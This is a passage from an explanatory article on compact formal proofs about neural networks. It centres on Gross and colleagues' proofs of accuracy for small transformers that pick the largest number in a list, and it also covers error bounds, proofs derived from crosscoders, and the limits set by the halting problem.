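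This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. It is more than 30,000 times shorter than even the lower estimate for running the model on every list. The proof also works well for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, trying every list would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy.

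### Shorter proofs with weaker guarantees

A still shorter proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it uses the fact that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. The program groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst copying behaviour found in the group. It counts a list as a failure if some other number comes too close to the largest.

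Worst cases chosen separately may not be able to occur together. Suppose one table contributes 0 or 10, depending on some number in the list, and another contributes 0 or −10 depending on the same number, so that they always cancel. Their separate minimums sum to −10, although the true total is always 0. Moving the shared part from one table to the other before taking the minimums avoids this mistake. This change raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

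Other proofs simplify the attention scores. There are 64 × 64 scores, one for each pair of a last number and a number it attends to. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all the variation in them, so the program can use this pattern alone and add an allowance for the error.

Altogether there were 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of these shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

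| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Grouped numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| One attention pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| One attention pattern, cheaper error allowance | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Simplifying the attention scores saves no operations in a network this small. It would save some only if there were many more numbers to choose from.

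### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values someone would still have to look up after accepting everything the proof assumes about the network's structure. The proof that tries every list leaves 2³⁰ values, since there are 64⁴ lists with 64 output scores each. The cubic proof leaves the 12,800 entries of the five tables.

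Shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained, which fits the idea that they need more understanding. But this correlation is partly built into the measure, since a program that looks up more values also does more work.

A comparison of proofs of the same length is more convincing. The single attention pattern describes some of the 151 networks better than others. Proofs that rely on the pattern give better guarantees for the networks it describes better, as expected if understanding matters. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's strength relative to the next one explained 41 percent of the variation in the guarantee. In four other sets of networks, it explained between 22 and 42 percent.

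The proofs also stayed long where Gross and colleagues did not understand how the network works. They knew that it copies numbers, but not how its small matrices work together to do so, and they found no way to check that part with little computation.

Most of the proofs need only a little understanding of the model, though. Gross and colleagues remark that they hadn't "really said much in our proofs about what the model is doing" until the limit became very tight. They had to use the fact that larger numbers get more attention only at that point, and they had known this fact before writing any proofs. They concede that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

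### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and after Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each, what remained had no visible structure. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one changes its score by about 7, so the noise is too small to change which of two numbers scores higher.

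A short proof has to establish this without multiplying the matrices, because that is the work it is meant to avoid. The available limits on the error get much worse as the method gets cheaper:

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the result can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch an input, then multiply | 43 |
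| Use the overall size of each matrix, then multiply | 2,732 |

The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so a possible error of 2,732 is too large for the proof to be useful. The last two methods assume that each matrix passes on the kind of error that the next one magnifies most. Unrelated noise almost never behaves this way, but a proof has to allow for it unless it shows why it can't happen.

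Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often "no short human-interpretable description" of why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability tools would not remove the problem. The researchers suggest estimating what typically happens, as ARC's mechanistic estimates do, instead of bounding the worst case.

### Proofs about other models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of a network. A verifier program receives the weights and the explanation, and a better explanation lets it guarantee more with less computation. Wu and colleagues applied this in 2025 to networks that had learned group operations, which include adding hours on a clock. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

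That paper addresses the need to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It shows how to turn any crosscoder, a dictionary of features that describes several layers of a network at once, into a proof. The possible error at each layer is the error from the layer before, multiplied by the most that the current layer can magnify it, plus a new error. For example, if every layer could triple an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 after four layers, even without new errors.

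The researchers tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The guarantee was useless for the whole model but not within a single layer of neurons. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so they trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. They then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. This preserved 63 percent of what the full crosscoder achieved, compared with 10 percent when trained without the penalty.

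Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of statement about larger models such as GPT-2. They put an upper limit on how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from the layer it describes when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining one autoencoder for this purpose lowered the limit by about 90 percent. Yet they could prove that only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest. This is partly because the model itself changed its next-word prediction for 21 percent of sentences after a single word was replaced with a synonym. Their verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so they check one layer at a time.

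None of this comes close to a useful proof about a complete language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still finds a clear gap between explaining mechanisms and guaranteeing safety.

### True properties without short proofs

If a rule accepted a small model only when its author also supplied a short proof of some property, it would reject many small models that have the property.

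No formula can set a limit on proof length that is always enough to show that a program never halts. Suppose a formula gave, for each program length, the number of pages sufficient to prove that any non-halting program of that length never halts. A computer could then check every text of up to that many pages, and if none was a valid proof, the program would have to halt. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so there is no such formula. The shortest proof that Antihydra never halts may be enormous, or there may be no proof.

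Programs that always finish can have the same problem. The one-line password checker with a random hash almost certainly rejects every 16-byte password, but the only known way to prove this is to try all 2¹²⁸ of them.

A rule about readability arguably should reject that checker, but it might also reject Gross and colleagues' networks. Those networks are right 99.92 percent of the time, yet none of the proofs in the table would satisfy a rule that required a guarantee of 99 percent accuracy within 2²⁵ operations.

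### Checking a proof without reading it

A short proof can also be unreadable. The cubic proof is short only in comparison with trying every list. Checking it at one operation per second would take more than a year. The general argument takes only a few pages, but it applies to every network of this design, trained or not, so what it establishes about a particular network depends on those millions of operations. The general argument isn't always illuminating either. Gross and colleagues introduce the proof of one step as "just by algebraic manipulation with no deep insight".

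So proofs have the same problem as programs. As with obfuscated programs, the length limit has to apply to the full text, because the phrase "the first valid proof of this statement, in order of length" describes even a trillion-line proof in a few hundred bits. Even within that limit, a proof can be as compressed and puzzling as a golfed program.

The usual reply is that nobody has to read a proof, because a computer can check it. This is a good reply for a reader who wants to know what the whole computation will do. As with the proof about five-state machines, a reader who trusts the checker needs to understand only the statement it confirms. The cubic proof shows that a network is right on at least a certain share of all lists, and a reader can rely on this without knowing what attention is.

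Checking a proof does not tell the reader what a step does or what a part is for, any more than the closed sets did for Turing machines. A proof could help if it showed something about a part, such as that the attention head always gives more weight to larger numbers, but someone has to think of that statement before it can be proved.

Even a proof about the whole network establishes only the specific statement proved. A guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy over all lists would still hold if the network failed on every list whose numbers are all below 7, because such lists are rare. Someone who mostly had lists of small numbers would need a different guarantee. Gross and colleagues' method can produce one, since the program can give more weight to some groups of lists than to others. In principle, the method works for any property that someone can define exactly. "Outputs the largest number"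 takes one line to define, but nobody has exactly defined many of the properties people would like to prove about a language model, such as honesty.
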